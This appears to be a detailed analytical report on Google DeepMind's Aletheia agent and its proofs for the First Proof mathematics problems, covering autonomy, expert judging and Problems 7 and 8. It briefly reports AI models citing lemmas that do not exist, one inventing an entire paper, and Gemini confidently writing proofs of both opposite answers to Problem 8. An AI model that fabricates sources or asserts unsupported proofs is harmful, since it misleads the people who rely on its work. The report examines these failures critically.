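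Cost also limited the experiment. The team stopped Af because of it and ran Aletheia under a time limit. When the agent returned no solution, it had either reported that it found none or run out of time. The team does not say which happened on which problem, so the agent might have solved some of them with more time.

Problem 10, by contrast, did not require Aletheia. Two of the report's authors, Aryan Mokhtari and David Woodruff, solved it with the public version of Deep Think, which uses far less computation, but they steered the model by hand. Their method gives as good a bound on the computation needed for each step as A's solution, and a better one than B's when there are many observations.

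### How far the run was autonomous

The DeepMind team names two borderline cases: a reader asking for clarification and an expert choosing among several attempts. Its own run provides some evidence on both.

Problem 8 supports the team's view that only an expert would know which step to ask about. Most of the experts found parts of B's proof vague, and one specifically identified the step that extends the smoothing from the corners of the surface along its edges. Deep Think had already received a general request, which took no expertise to write, to find skipped steps and fill them in. It found none and marked the proof as correct. If the team had asked about the step the expert identified, the answer might have satisfied the two experts who considered the proof incomplete, or it might have exposed a real error. The team didn't ask, which kept expert guidance out of the test but left the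 result disputed.

B's answer to Problem 5 raises a similar difficulty. B used an outdated definition of the "slice filtration", the system of layers that the question is about. The experts agreed that the question was ambiguous, and one sentence from a person would have cleared it up. A colleague would certainly offer that sentence, but it would also tell the model what the problem is about, which is very close to the help in isolating the core of the problem that the organisers prohibited. Because the team read the rule strictly, B lost a chance at this problem, but the combined score was unaffected because A had read the question as intended.

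An expert who selects the best of many attempts adds nothing to the proof, but can greatly improve the score. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, the chance that at least one of two independent attempts is right is 19%. With twenty attempts, the chance is 88%, although the model is no better. The improvement depends on someone who can recognise the right answer.

The team distinguishes between kinds of human selection when it calls work "autonomous". It calls Mokhtari and Woodruff's work on Problem 10 "not strictly autonomous", because they generated several answers, picked the two strongest and had the model compare and combine them. Their choice therefore shaped what the model wrote next, whereas in the main run people chose only after the system had finished. This distinction is reasonable if the question is who wrote the proof. The team also used the word this way before. In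 their earlier paper on Aletheia, Feng and colleagues describe four Erdős solutions as autonomous, although mathematicians had to find them among 200 graded answers.

That line is less useful for judging what the agent can do without an expert. A reader who knew nothing about topology would have received two confidently written proofs for Problem 7 that had both passed two rounds of automatic checking, and could not have told which to discard.

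For that purpose, the single agents' scores, four for A and five for B, are better measures than six. They are also closer to the organisers' own tests. In their preliminary trials, Abouzaid and colleagues gave each system one attempt and did not follow up or repeat any query, though they expected that doing so could have produced better answers.

All of this relies on the team's own account of the run. The organisers had asked participants to share complete transcripts if they could, and the published prompts and outputs show what the team typed and what it got back, but they cannot show that there were no other attempts. The team's account is more credible because it disclosed an aborted setting, late runs and a misnamed file, which outsiders would not easily have discovered. For the second batch, Abouzaid and colleagues ran every system themselves, so they did not have to trust participants'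 accounts, and they describe the autonomy of those systems as "near-guaranteed".

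## Problems 7 and 8: the hardest proof and the disputed one

The score on Problems 7 and 8 depends entirely on Aletheia B, because Aletheia A's proofs failed. All three experts who judged B's proof for Problem 7 accepted it. The experts who judged B's proof for Problem 8 disagreed about whether it was complete, although none reported an error.

### What Problem 7 asks

A manifold is a space that looks like ordinary flat space near every point, as the surface of a doughnut does in two dimensions. It is closed if it is finite in extent and has no boundary. Its fundamental group records the loops that cannot shrink to a point. If we unroll the manifold until all of those loops come open, we get its universal cover. For the doughnut surface, this is an infinite plane, and the fundamental group acts by shifting it. For any manifold, every element of the fundamental group except the identity moves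 every point of the universal cover.

The groups in Problem 7 are uniform lattices, such as the symmetry group of a pattern that fills a curved space like the hyperbolic plane with copies of one finite tile. Some of these patterns have half-turn symmetry. Doing a half-turn twice changes nothing, so it is an element of order two, called 2-torsion. But a half-turn leaves its centre fixed, so the curved space cannot be the universal cover of a manifold with this fundamental group. Weinberger asked whether some other space can be.

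That other space has to be rationally acyclic. Homology counts the holes in a space, and rational homology ignores any hole that disappears when multiplied by a nonzero whole number. A space is rationally acyclic if it has the same rational homology as a single point. This is a weaker condition than being able to shrink to a point. If the universal cover of a closed manifold can shrink to a point, the manifold's fundamental group has no torsion. But Fowler (2012), in *Finiteness properties for some rational Poincaré duality groups*, constructed a closed manifold whose universal cover is rationally acyclic although its fundamental group has torsion.

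Torsion alone therefore does not rule out such a manifold, so a proof has to use the fact that the group is a lattice. Fowler had shown in his doctoral thesis that no such manifold exists when a uniform lattice has torsion of odd order. The case of order two is the open problem from Weinberger's 2023 book that Feng and colleagues mention.

### Why Aletheia A's proof fails

A tried to get a contradiction from the Euler characteristic. For a shape made of finitely many pieces, this is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces, and so on with alternating signs. A double cover of the shape has two copies of every piece, so its Euler characteristic is twice the original and therefore even.

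Suppose that the manifold in Problem 7 exists, and call its universal cover U. The element γ of order two moves every point of U. If we glue each point to its image under γ, we get a space V, and U is a double cover of V. By the doubling rule, U would have an even Euler characteristic. But U has the same rational homology as a point, so its Euler characteristic is 1.

A used a variant written χ_c, which suits infinite spaces. As Sun reconstructs the argument, A considered the Lefschetz number L, which measures how γ acts on the homology of U. It showed correctly that L is 1 or −1, and that

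χ_c(V) = ½(χ_c(U) + L).

It then asserted the doubling rule, χ_c(U) = 2χ_c(V). Together with the formula, this gives L = 0, which is the contradiction A wanted.

The doubling rule is false here. U consists of infinitely many pieces, so we have to calculate the Euler characteristic from homology instead of by counting pieces. A claimed that the rule still holds as long as the homology is finite. Weinberger disproves this with a counterexample in the comments that Abouzaid and colleagues published with the official solutions.

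The projective plane is a sphere with opposite points glued together. If we attach infinitely many extra spheres to it at one point, the double cover of the resulting space is an ordinary sphere with infinitely many extra spheres attached at each of two opposite points. The symmetry that exchanges opposite points also exchanges the extra spheres in pairs, but it maps the ordinary sphere to itself and reverses its orientation.

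We want to get rid of all these spheres by attaching solid balls, always in pairs that the symmetry exchanges. With finitely many extra spheres, the original sphere would be left over, but with infinitely many we can regroup. In rational homology, each exchanged pair gives one class that the symmetry preserves and one whose sign it reverses. We match the original sphere with the preserved class from the first pair, the reversed class from the first pair with the preserved class from the second, and so on without end, just as a full hotel with infinitely many rooms can take another guest if every guest moves along by one room. Afterwards, the double cover and the space below it both have the rational homology of a point. Both therefore have Euler characteristic 1, so the double cover's Euler characteristic is not twice that of the space below it.

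Another flaw in A's reasoning is that it doesn't depend on the group being a lattice, so it would rule out Fowler's manifold with torsion of order two, which exists. A gave two arguments for its answer, but Feng and colleagues found that both relied on the same false claim.

### What a correct proof has to use

Weinberger's comments rule out any proof that uses only finiteness and Poincaré duality. He cites a space from Fowler's work whose fundamental group is a uniform lattice with 2-torsion. The space behaves like a finite complex, a shape made of finitely many pieces, in rational homology. It also satisfies rational Poincaré duality, a matching between holes of complementary dimensions that all closed orientable manifolds have. A proof that used only these two properties would imply that this space cannot exist. The AI proofs in the organisers' own trials used nothing else, so they had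 to contain a mistake.

A correct proof therefore needs some property that manifolds have and Fowler's space lacks.

### Aletheia B's proof

B assumed that the manifold exists and compared it with a manifold that comes from the lattice itself. By Selberg's lemma, the lattice Γ contains a torsion-free subgroup Γ₀ that is only finitely many times smaller than Γ. Dividing the universal cover U by Γ₀ gives a closed manifold M₀, and dividing the lattice's own curved space by Γ₀ gives another, X₀. The element γ acts on both as an involution, a symmetry that is its own inverse.

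The curved space can be shrunk to a point, so we can construct a map f from M₀ to X₀ that respects the involution. Both manifolds have the same rational homology, and hence the same dimension, so the degree D of f, the net number of times that M₀ wraps around X₀, is a nonzero whole number. B then proved two contradictory statements about D.

**D is even.** A finite group of symmetries of the curved space fixes a point, so γ fixes some point x of X₀. But γ fixes no point of M₀. If it did, it would agree with an element of Γ₀ at some point of U. Different elements of Γ send each point of U to different places, so γ would belong to Γ₀, which is impossible because Γ₀ has no elements of order two.

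This makes D even, at least for smooth manifolds, because D counts points that come in pairs. After a small adjustment of f that keeps the symmetry, D is the number of points of M₀ that f sends to x, counted with signs. The involution permutes these points and fixes none of them, so it pairs them up.

B reached the same result with more advanced tools. It used equivariant cohomology, which takes the involution into account. If D were odd, f would embed the equivariant cohomology of X₀ in that of M₀. By a localisation theorem, what remains of each after a standard algebraic step depends only on the fixed points. What remains is nonzero for X₀ and zero for M₀, so the embedding is impossible and D must be even. B credited the theorem to Atiyah and Borel, but Feng and colleagues trace the version it used to a 1988 paper by Dwyer and Wilkerson.

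**D is 1 or −1.** B used the higher signature, an invariant that combines a manifold's duality with information about its fundamental group. Since M₀ and X₀ have the same real homology, their duality structures differ only by the factor D. Over the real numbers, rescaling x turns Dx² into y² or −y² for any nonzero D, just as setting y = 3x turns 9x² into y². The higher signatures of M₀ and X₀ therefore agree up to sign, whatever the size of D.

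For manifolds, we can also calculate the higher signature from the L-class, which measures how the tangent directions twist from place to place. It has parts in several dimensions, and the leading part is always the whole manifold, counted once. A procedure called the assembly map turns the L-class into the higher signature. The strong Novikov conjecture is the statement that this map loses no rational information. It is open in general, but Gennadi Kasparov proved it in 1988 for a class of groups that includes Γ₀. B could therefore work backwards from the higher signatures to the L-classes and compare their leading parts. The comparison gives

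f₊[M₀] = [X₀] or −[X₀],

where the brackets stand for the whole manifold as a homology class and f₊ for the effect of f on it. But f₊[M₀] = D[X₀] by the definition of degree, so D is 1 or −1. No even number is, and the manifold cannot exist.

B's argument uses manifold structure in the step that links the higher signature to the L-class. Fowler's space has enough duality to define a higher signature over the real numbers, but it is not a manifold, so its signature need not come from a class whose leading part is the whole space counted once. B's argument therefore fails for Fowler's space at this step, as it should. B's proof that D is even also needs duality with coefficients modulo 2, which every closed manifold has but which rational duality does not imply.

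B stated the link without proving it or citing a source. Sun splits it into two facts, one about the assembly map and one about the L-class, and connects both to published results. Authors define the L-class with different numerical factors, but this would not affect B's conclusion. M₀ and X₀ have the same dimension, so the factor would multiply both leading parts equally.

Selberg's lemma applies to linear groups, which consist of matrices. Weinberger's problem does not state that Γ is linear, and some semisimple groups are not. B simply called Γ linear. According to Sun, specialists in this area take linearity for granted. It would be unfair to count this against B alone, because the official proof also needs the assumption when it begins by passing to a torsion-free subgroup, and Weinberger's comments refer to a "linear semisimple group".

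### The human proof of Problem 7

Cappell, Weinberger and Yan's proof takes about a page and uses the same idea as B. They use real coefficients so that the higher signature does not depend on the degree, and then use the Novikov conjecture to show that the degree is one. They work with L-theory, an algebraic theory of duality, whereas B used K-theory.

Cappell, Weinberger and Yan end their proof differently, by looking at the class that each manifold represents in the homology of Γ modulo 2 rather than at whether the degree is even. They use an argument from a 1987 paper by Weinberger to show that this class depends only on the involution's fixed points. The class is zero for the cover of the supposed manifold, where the involution has no fixed points, but nonzero for the manifold from the lattice. A map of degree one would make the two classes equal, which is a contradiction.

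B therefore found the central idea of the human proof but completed the argument differently. Its originality is harder to judge, because Weinberger's book contains a proof of Fowler's theorem for odd torsion that B might have adapted. B cited neither the book nor Fowler. It still had to choose an approach that avoids Weinberger's objection, which A and the models in the organisers' trials failed to do.

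### What Problem 8 asks

Problem 8 concerns surfaces in four-dimensional space, whose coordinates can be split into two planes, (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂). Every small patch of a surface casts a shadow on each plane. The surface is Lagrangian if the signed areas of each patch's two shadows cancel. A polyhedral Lagrangian surface is made of flat polygons that each satisfy this condition.

ChatGPT gave Alfieri and Novak (2026) a simple example, which they describe in *Research Report*. Given a polygon P in the first plane and a polygon Q in the second, the pairs consisting of a point on P and a point on Q form a doughnut surface in four dimensions. Each face combines an edge of P with an edge of Q, so both of its shadows are line segments, which have no area. Each vertex combines a corner of P with a corner of Q, and four faces meet there, as Problem 8 requires.

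This surface is easy to smooth, because we can round off the corners of both polygons. But the smooth surfaces must also be related by a Hamiltonian isotopy, a kind of motion that limits how areas can change. In the example, the rounded curves must enclose the same areas as the original polygons, so if we cut off a corner, the curve must bulge outwards nearby to compensate. Abouzaid asks whether, under this restriction, we can smooth every polyhedral Lagrangian surface with four faces at each vertex.

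A small sphere around a vertex meets the surface in a closed loop, with one arc for each of the four faces. If the loop were knotted, smoothing could be impossible. But Alfieri and Novak note that a knot needs at least six straight sticks, so a loop of four arcs can't be knotted.

### Aletheia B's four steps

For two directions a and b, let ω(a, b) be the sum of the signed shadow areas of the parallelogram with sides a and b. This sum is zero whenever a and b lie in the same Lagrangian face.

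1. **Splitting at a vertex.** Four edges leave the vertex in directions r₁, r₂, r₃ and r₄, in order around it. Neighbouring edges share a face, so ω is zero for each neighbouring pair. Suppose that the four directions span the whole space. If ω(r₁, r₃) were zero too, ω would vanish between r₁ and every other direction, which is impossible. From this B deduced that r₁ and r₃ span one plane, that r₂ and r₄ span another, and that ω treats the two planes as independent. The vertex is then a corner in one plane combined with a corner in the other, just as in the polygon example. B dealt separately with vertices where the surface only folds along a line or is completely flat.
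2. **Local rounding.** B replaced each of the two corners with a smooth curve. The curve cuts inside the corner and bulges outside it by equal amounts, so the net area between the two is zero. Combining the two curves gives a smooth Lagrangian surface near the vertex.
3. **Interpolation along edges.** The rounding continues along each edge with a constant profile, like a moulding. But an edge joins two vertices, and their profiles may differ. B let one profile change gradually into the other along the edge. This would normally spoil the Lagrangian condition, so B also shifted the surface in the remaining direction, by an amount given by the function H that drives the change. B checked by calculation that the two effects on ω cancel.
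4. **Global assembly.** B joined the pieces into one smooth surface and shrank the roundings to recover the original. To show that the motion is Hamiltonian, it needed the flux to be zero, which means that a loop on the surface sweeps out no net area as the surface moves. B argued that this follows because every local change encloses zero area.

Other attempts show that the splitting was useful. Alfieri and Novak, with colleagues at the University of Georgia, spent 8 to 13 February on this problem with ChatGPT 5.2. They smoothed the surface away from its vertices, using an argument they wrote themselves after judging ChatGPT's version to be nonsense. At the vertices a possible obstruction remained, the Maslov index, which measures how the tangent planes turn around the vertex, and they ran out of time to calculate it. B's splitting makes that calculation unnecessary, because we can always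 round two separate corners. *A First Proof Sprint* (2026), which describes another AI-assisted attempt, contains the same splitting and a numerical test in which the Maslov index was zero for all 998 random vertices.

### The gap in the last two steps

In a summary that Feng and colleagues paraphrase, one expert praised the "nice linear algebra observation" behind the first two steps. The expert considered B's technique for the edges more powerful than necessary but acceptable, and called the explanation for zero flux "sketchy to say the least". Another reviewer thought the interpolation along the edges was the shakiest part.

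The difficulty with the edges is that B used one set of coordinates at each vertex and another along each edge. To join the pieces, we have to know that they still fit after the change of coordinates. B wrote that they merge "flawlessly" but did not work through the change.

The interpolation also has a small error. B keeps the profile constant only in "small neighborhoods" of an edge's ends, but the rounding at a vertex may extend further along the edge, so the two constructions can interfere as written. This is easy to fix because B shrinks the roundings in Step 4 anyway, and small enough roundings fit inside those neighborhoods.

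Abouzaid had found similar gaps in the best two solutions from the organisers' trials. Both smoothed the vertices correctly, with essentially the same linear algebra as his own proof, but went wrong when joining the pieces. One relied on choosing non-overlapping regions around the edges and the vertices, which is impossible because every edge ends at a vertex. The other changed the surface near the vertices and then treated the edges as if they still had their original shape. Abouzaid writes that long calculations with changes of coordinates could repair both.

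B avoided these two errors. It started the edge step from the profiles the vertex step produced, and it compared the profiles from both ends in a single plane that depends only on the edge and its two faces. This removes much of the difficulty with coordinates, but B did not explain why.

A's proof did not get this far. One expert found it "sketchy in some important places", with gaps that were arguably errors. Another thought it was close to correct.

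### How the human proof avoids the gap

Abouzaid joins functions together rather than pieces of surface. In a single plane, for example, a right-angled corner turned by 45 degrees is the graph of |q|, which is the derivative of q|q|/2. If we replace q|q|/2 with a smooth function that differs from it only near zero, the graph of the new derivative is a rounded corner. The net area between the old curve and the new one is zero because the two functions agree on both sides of the corner.

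To do this in four dimensions, Abouzaid chooses a Lagrangian plane through each point of the polyhedral surface that crosses the surface there. Near a vertex, all the planes are parallel. Along an edge, the space of possible choices is contractible, so we can connect the choice at one end to the choice at the other. Then any suitable function on the surface with a small enough derivative gives a smooth Lagrangian surface nearby.

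Functions are easy to join, because we can take weighted averages of them. The remaining danger is that the weights change too abruptly. Over a region of width ε, they can change at a rate of up to about 1/ε. But the functions differ there by only about ε², so the effect is of order ε and disappears as ε shrinks. The motion is Hamiltonian because all the surfaces come from functions. This resolves both points where B was vague, and Abouzaid expects that experts can extend the method to higher dimensions.

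His proof also has a small omission. In his lemma about vertices, he assumes that a vertex that is not flat always splits into two corners. This fails if the surface only folds along a line through the vertex, a case B treated separately. We can fix this by treating such a vertex as part of an edge. A specialist's proof can evidently omit a case too, and readers would normally consider the fix a minor revision.

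### Five votes to two

Of the seven experts on Problem 8, four specialized in symplectic geometry, the field to which Lagrangian surfaces belong, and three worked in adjacent fields. Five accepted B's proof. The other two, one from each group, considered it incomplete because it lacked detail.

Feng and colleagues write that all seven essentially agreed about the mathematics. Most of them, and therefore at least two of those who accepted the proof, thought it needed revisions before publication. They disagreed about whether the revisions would be minor, which was part of the DeepMind team's definition of "correct". One who accepted the proof did not think it was perfect but wrote that it was "reasonable to count it as a correct proof".

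The case for accepting B's proof is that the missing arguments appear to be short. The argument for zero flux is one example. We can move any loop on the surface so that it avoids the vertices and crosses each edge near one end, where the profile is constant. As the surface moves, the loop then sweeps out area only at these crossings. The area there is zero because B chose every profile to enclose no net area with the original corner. B had everything needed for this argument but compressed it into one sentence.

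The case against counting B's proof as correct is that joining the pieces is the difficult part of Problem 8. Abouzaid calls his own lemma about vertices a linear algebra exercise, and the models in the organisers' trials could also do that part. B's proof was precise about this routine part but vague about joining the pieces, where the other models had failed. Abouzaid also counted the mistakes in those models' proofs as errors even though he thought they could be repaired. By that standard, a proof is not correct just because someone else could complete it.

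The confident wording of B's proof should not count in its favour. Gordana Matić, who took part in the experiment at Georgia, asked Google's Gemini Pro to prove in one conversation that the answer to Problem 8 was yes, and in another that it was no. Alfieri and Novak report that its replies sounded confident both times that it could give a valid proof. They listed three unfilled gaps in their own argument and did not call it a proof.

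The majority seems to have the better case under the DeepMind team's definition, because the gaps could apparently be filled in about a page and don't seem to reflect a flaw in the method. The two dissenters would be right under a stricter rule that required a proof to be complete as submitted.

Later work has not settled the matter. Sun's step-by-step checker accepted B's proof, which is mild evidence that the gaps can be filled, but simpler automatic checks tended to reject it. Sun also classed the proof as valid, but did so because the DeepMind team's experts had, so this is not an independent opinion. Nobody appears to have published a completed version of the proof or a refutation of it.

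## How the solutions were judged and by whom

On five of the six problems, every expert the DeepMind team consulted accepted the proposed proof; the experts disagreed only on Problem 8. In total, there were at least 20 votes in favour and two against, but the survey was small and Aletheia's own developers ran it. How strong this evidence is depends on who the experts were and how carefully they read the proofs.

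### Who voted

The team first judged Aletheia's answers itself, with help from colleagues on some. It then collected independent opinions from at least two academic mathematicians per problem, and asked more people when the first ones were less confident. Some of these mathematicians were partly affiliated with Google, as are several of the report's authors, including Feng, who also works at Berkeley. The team does not list who judged which proof, so outsiders cannot tell whether any author's opinion counted as a vote.

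The acknowledgements suggest that the team found well-qualified readers. The people thanked for help include Jim Fowler, who proved the odd-torsion counterpart of Problem 7, and Daniel Miao and Gilad Lerman, who with Kileel wrote the 2024 paper behind Problem 9.

Feng and colleagues give the votes in both a summary table and the text. The numbers below are votes for "correct" out of all votes.

| Problem | Summary table | Text, A's proof | Text, B's proof |
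|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| 5 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 3 | Not checked further, because B misread the question |
| 7 | 3 of 3 | Critically flawed | 3 of 3 |
| 8 | 5 of 7 | Inadequate | 5 of 7 |
| 9 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| 10 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |

The two counts disagree on Problems 2 and 5, and the team does not explain why. Perhaps one more expert replied after the team wrote the text. The score is the same either way, since all the votes on these problems were favourable. On Problem 9, the team had put forward the proof from the aborted setting Af. In the text, the four votes are for A's "solutions", in the plural, so they presumably cover Af's proof too.

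A unanimous vote from two or three people is weaker evidence than it looks. If the team had asked only two of the seven experts on Problem 8, chosen at random, there would have been a 48% chance that both accepted the proof, and with three experts, a 29% chance that all did.

Before the deadline, three specialists in symplectic geometry from outside Google all accepted B's proof for Problem 8. The team asked for more opinions only because a mathematician inside the company had reservations. If the first three kept to their view, the other four split evenly. The insider was stricter than those three, which is some evidence that people with ties to Google did not go easy on Aletheia. But it also means that the size of each panel depended on whether someone happened to raise a doubt. Nobody seems to have done so on Problem 7, where the score is based on three votes, or on the final verdict for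 Problem 10, which is based on two.

### What "correct" meant

The team counted a proof as correct if it was publishable after minor revisions, citing a comment by the organisers on the Zulip forum in support. This threshold was not unusually lenient, since referees whom the organisers appointed for the second batch used almost the same one. *ProofCouncil* (2026), a paper on one of the systems they graded, reports their threshold as "correct up to at most minor revisions".

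The standard works well for a proof that is complete or contains a false step. It works less well for B's proof for Problem 8, in which the experts found no error but most found parts vague. When a journal asks for minor revisions, it relies on the author to make them, and an editor or referee can check the result. Here the author was a program, and the team had decided not to ask it for anything more, so the experts had to estimate the size of a revision that nobody would request. The specialists on Problem 8 split in much the same way as the other experts, even though a specialist who can easily fill a gap will naturally call it minor.

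Under other definitions, the same opinions would have produced a different result. In *RMA*, a paper on a rival mathematics agent, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2026) gave their evaluators a third option, "inconclusive", for proofs with a potentially repairable gap or an unsupported step that prevented a confident judgment. Most of the DeepMind team's experts, including some who voted for B's proof, described it in similar terms.

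Feng and colleagues admit that many of their solutions break the organisers' citation rule, so a literal reading would disqualify proofs that every expert accepted. The organisers' comments on their own trials, which Abouzaid and colleagues reprinted in March, suggest that they did not read the rule so literally. Kolda noted that a model's answer to Problem 10 lacked appropriate citations, but still called it correct. Hairer, however, rejected an answer to Problem 1 because it relied on the sketch from his homepage for the whole proof.

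The rule also makes invented sources easier to catch. In the trials on Problem 5, some models cited nonexistent lemmas from a well-known paper by Hill, Hopkins and Ravenel, and one made up an entire paper. Aletheia's proof for Problem 2 omitted statement numbers, a much milder lapse because its sources were real.

### Verdicts that changed after the deadline

By the evening of 13 February, the team had judged nine proofs by A and B. By 24 February, it had reversed three of those verdicts and questioned a fourth.

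| Proof | 13 February | 24 February |
|---|---|---|
| Problem 7, B | Probably incorrect | Correct |
| Problem 8, A | Correct | Inadequate |
| Problem 8, B | Correct | Correct, but disputed |
| Problem 10, A | Incorrect | Correct |

A's solution to Problem 10 changed status because of a miscommunication between one expert and the lead author. When the experts looked again, they accepted the solution and preferred it to B's, which the team had already put forward. A's solution does part of the calculation once in advance, so the amount of computation in each later step does not depend on the number of observations.

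The team lacked the time and expertise to check B's proof for Problem 7, so the first verdict was hardly an assessment of it.

A's proof for Problem 8 is therefore the one clear case in which experts read a proof, accepted it and then changed their minds. All three had called it correct after a quick look. If each had a one-in-three chance of missing the gaps, independently of the others, all three would have missed them only about 4% of the time. More likely, gaps of this kind are easy to miss in a quick reading, or all three readers concentrated on the same parts of the proof.

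Quick appraisal was of some use, since the favourable verdicts on Problems 2, 5 and 9 all held up. An expert can probably tell fairly quickly whether a proof uses a sensible method and avoids the known obstacles, but someone has to work through the proof to confirm that every step is there. Approval on the night of the deadline was therefore good evidence that an approach was promising, but much weaker evidence that the proof was complete.

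That night the team counted five problems as solved (2, 5, 8, 9 and 10). Feng and colleagues write that the best-of-2 results from the deadline agree with the final ones, which is true of the proofs they put forward but not of how many they believed were correct.

When the team revised its verdicts, the reviewers could also read the official solutions. This must have helped with Problem 7, where B's central idea was the same as in the human proof. Comparing a new proof with a known one is a sensible way to check it, but a reader who has just seen the official argument may fill in missing steps without noticing.

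### What the organisers confirmed

Abouzaid confirmed only that Aletheia's solutions existed before the deadline. He did not confirm that they were correct or that Aletheia had produced them without help. The organisers have published comments only on AI proofs from their own trials.

Those comments still show where other models went wrong. On Problem 2, some answers let the special function depend on the representation of the smaller group, which makes the question much easier. The best answer fixed the function in advance, as Nelson required, and reduced the problem to showing that a certain integral is not always zero. It then tried to make the quantity inside the integral constant, which is impossible in general.

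Aletheia A avoided both mistakes. It fixed the function first and arrived at the same integral as Nelson. It then assumed that the integral was zero for every shifted copy of a standard test vector. Using a finite version of the Fourier transform, it deduced that an average of this vector would have to be nonzero, but also zero because the smaller representation has no nonzero vector with that much symmetry. The integral is therefore nonzero for at least one shifted copy.

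On three other problems, models available to the public had already come close to a solution. Kileel described the best trial answer to Problem 9 as essentially correct, and Kolda considered the best one for Problem 10 better than her own. On Problem 5, Blumberg found that the best answers had essentially the right definition and theorem, although parts of their proofs were sketchy or garbled. These earlier results make the experts' verdicts on Aletheia easier to believe, especially for Problem 10, which had the smallest panel. There is no similar support for Problems 7 and 8, where the trial proofs failed.

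### Later readings by mathematicians

Feng and colleagues linked a public Zulip thread for each of the six problems, where any mathematician could raise an objection. But nobody was obliged to read the proofs, and silence may mean only that few people were interested. In June, Sun still classed all nine accepted Aletheia proofs as valid, so no fatal objection seems to have become widely known by then. However, Sun took these classifications from the DeepMind team's experts, and appealed to a consensus among mathematicians on Zulip only for two OpenAI proofs, on Problems 4 and 6.

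Zhao and colleagues provided a more independent check. They recruited ten mathematicians to judge first-batch solutions from several systems, including the six that Aletheia had released. At least three people separately read each problem's solutions, in random order and without knowing which system had written which proof. Zhao and colleagues paid them by the hour, whatever their verdict. A solution counted as correct only if all of its readers said so, and as inconclusive if they disagreed.

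The readers unanimously judged five of Aletheia's six solutions correct, and one was inconclusive. The DeepMind team's own votes would give the same result under this rule. The summary table in *RMA* gives only totals, so it does not identify the inconclusive proof, but Problem 8 is the obvious candidate. The readers also rejected all ten answers from each of two commercial research tools, so they were not generally lenient.

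The check by Zhao and colleagues is the best outside evidence for Aletheia's score, because they were comparing Aletheia with their own agent and had no reason to flatter it. But to cover all ten problems three times, the ten readers had to judge at least three each on average, and the problems come from very different fields. Readers could decline problems outside their expertise, but some must still have judged work some way from their speciality. Aletheia's proofs had also been public since February, so readers who had followed the discussion might have recognised them.

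### Automatic and formal checks

Sun's step-by-step checker used an OpenAI model, which makes it less likely to miss the same errors as the Gemini models that wrote the proofs. It confirmed six of the nine Aletheia proofs, covering Problems 2, 5, 8 and 9. It did not confirm B's proof for Problem 7 or either solution to Problem 10.

Its objection on Problem 10 was pedantic but not baseless. Both solutions divide by numbers on the diagonal of a matrix. The problem requires only that the matrix be positive semidefinite, so some of those numbers can be zero. Specialists assume they are positive, as they typically are in practice, and the human experts did not count this against Aletheia.

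The results for the two proofs of Problem 7 were more mixed. The checker rejected A's proof in all three trials, while simpler automatic checks accepted it. Sun then isolated the first of A's two arguments, added the assumption that the group is linear, and ran the checker ten more times. It rejected the argument nine times, sometimes for a poor reason. It objected that A's false rule about Euler characteristics contradicted something A had already established, but a proof by contradiction is supposed to reach a contradiction.

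B's proof failed all three trials because the checker would not assume that the group was linear. When Sun supplied this assumption and a sketch of a reference solution, the checker eventually accepted the proof. It initially marked the step linking the higher signature to the L-class as false because a theorem by Rosenberg and Weinberger seemed to contradict it, but withdrew the objection after rereading the source and finding that the theorem concerned a different construction. It then filled the two remaining gaps with published results and a short argument of its own. The run supports the view that B's proof can be completed, but it is weaker evidence that the proof was convincing as written, because the checker needed outside help.

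Agreement between an AI checker and the human verdicts is also weaker evidence now that the proofs and verdicts are public. When Sun asked Gemini 3.1 Pro simply to find flaws or gaps, it classified all 21 test proofs correctly, but Sun suspects its training may have included online material about First Proof. For the main experiment, Sun inspected the logs and repeated any run in which such material appeared.

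A Lean proof would give a much stronger guarantee, but the known Lean versions of first-batch solutions do not include any of Aletheia's. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026) describes Archon, an agent that translates prose proofs into Lean. Its developers tested it on OpenAI's proofs for Problems 4 and 6, for which Aletheia had returned no solution. They chose these problems partly because Lean's main library already covered much of the background. Archon formalised Problem 6 by itself and Problem 4 after one hint.

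Formalising B's proof for Problem 7 would be harder because it would also require formalising the deep results it cites, such as Kasparov's theorem. This may still be feasible. For a later proof in algebra, Archon wrote about 19,000 lines of Lean in roughly 80 hours, including key results from six earlier papers.

Even a Lean proof would not resolve the split vote on Problem 8. The two dissenters objected that B had left gaps in its proof. Archon fills in missing arguments as it translates, so a successful translation would show only that those gaps can be filled.

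### What blind refereeing would have added

Zhao and colleagues hid the names of the systems, but only after the official solutions and the DeepMind team's verdicts were public. If the organisers had appointed blind referees before the release, as they did for later problems, the referees could not have used the official proofs to fill in missing steps. The organisers would also have chosen the experts and defined "correct", instead of leaving both to a team with a stake in the result. They could also have fixed the number of referees in advance, so that a proof did not face more scrutiny just because one person had doubts.

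The DeepMind team could also have measured the referees' error rate by including proofs with known flaws. A's proofs for Problems 7 and 8 would have been good test cases because both look finished. A vote of three to none would be weak evidence if referees often accepted such proofs, but even two votes would be fairly strong evidence if they almost always caught the flaws. The team's survey gives no estimate of this error rate.

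Blind referees might not have agreed with one another. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) started with 39 solutions from the second batch and excluded those from one error-prone system and any on which the referees disagreed, which left 16. The excluded system can account for at most ten of the 23 dropped solutions, so the referees must have disagreed on at least 13 of the 39, a larger share than the one split among Aletheia's six solutions.

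## What other systems did on the same ten problems

People ran many systems besides Aletheia on the first batch. Commercial models solved only Problems 9 and 10 when the organisers tested them just before the release. An unreleased OpenAI model probably solved five problems, including two that Aletheia left unanswered.

### The organisers' tests

On 4 and 5 February, Abouzaid and colleagues put the questions to Gemini 3.0 Deep Think and ChatGPT 5.2 Pro. They wrote two prompts, and in both they told the model that the question had an answer and asked for a complete proof to the standards of the mathematical literature. In one they warned that the answer might not be on the internet, and in the other they told the model to reason without searching the web. The contributors then commented on the best answers to their own problems.

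The best answer to Problem 9 came from the prompt that discouraged searching. The model arranged the rescaled numbers into four large tables. Its equations, like Kileel's, were the determinants formed from any five rows and five columns. These determinants have degree five however many matrices there are, as the problem requires. The model's proof that the equations work differed from Kileel's. In other runs the model's answer was that no such equations exist, apparently because of confusion about the set-up halfway through.

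Kolda reports in *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* that both models solved Problem 10. Their answers were so alike that she suspected a published source that neither had cited, and her suspicion led her to the 2016 preprint.

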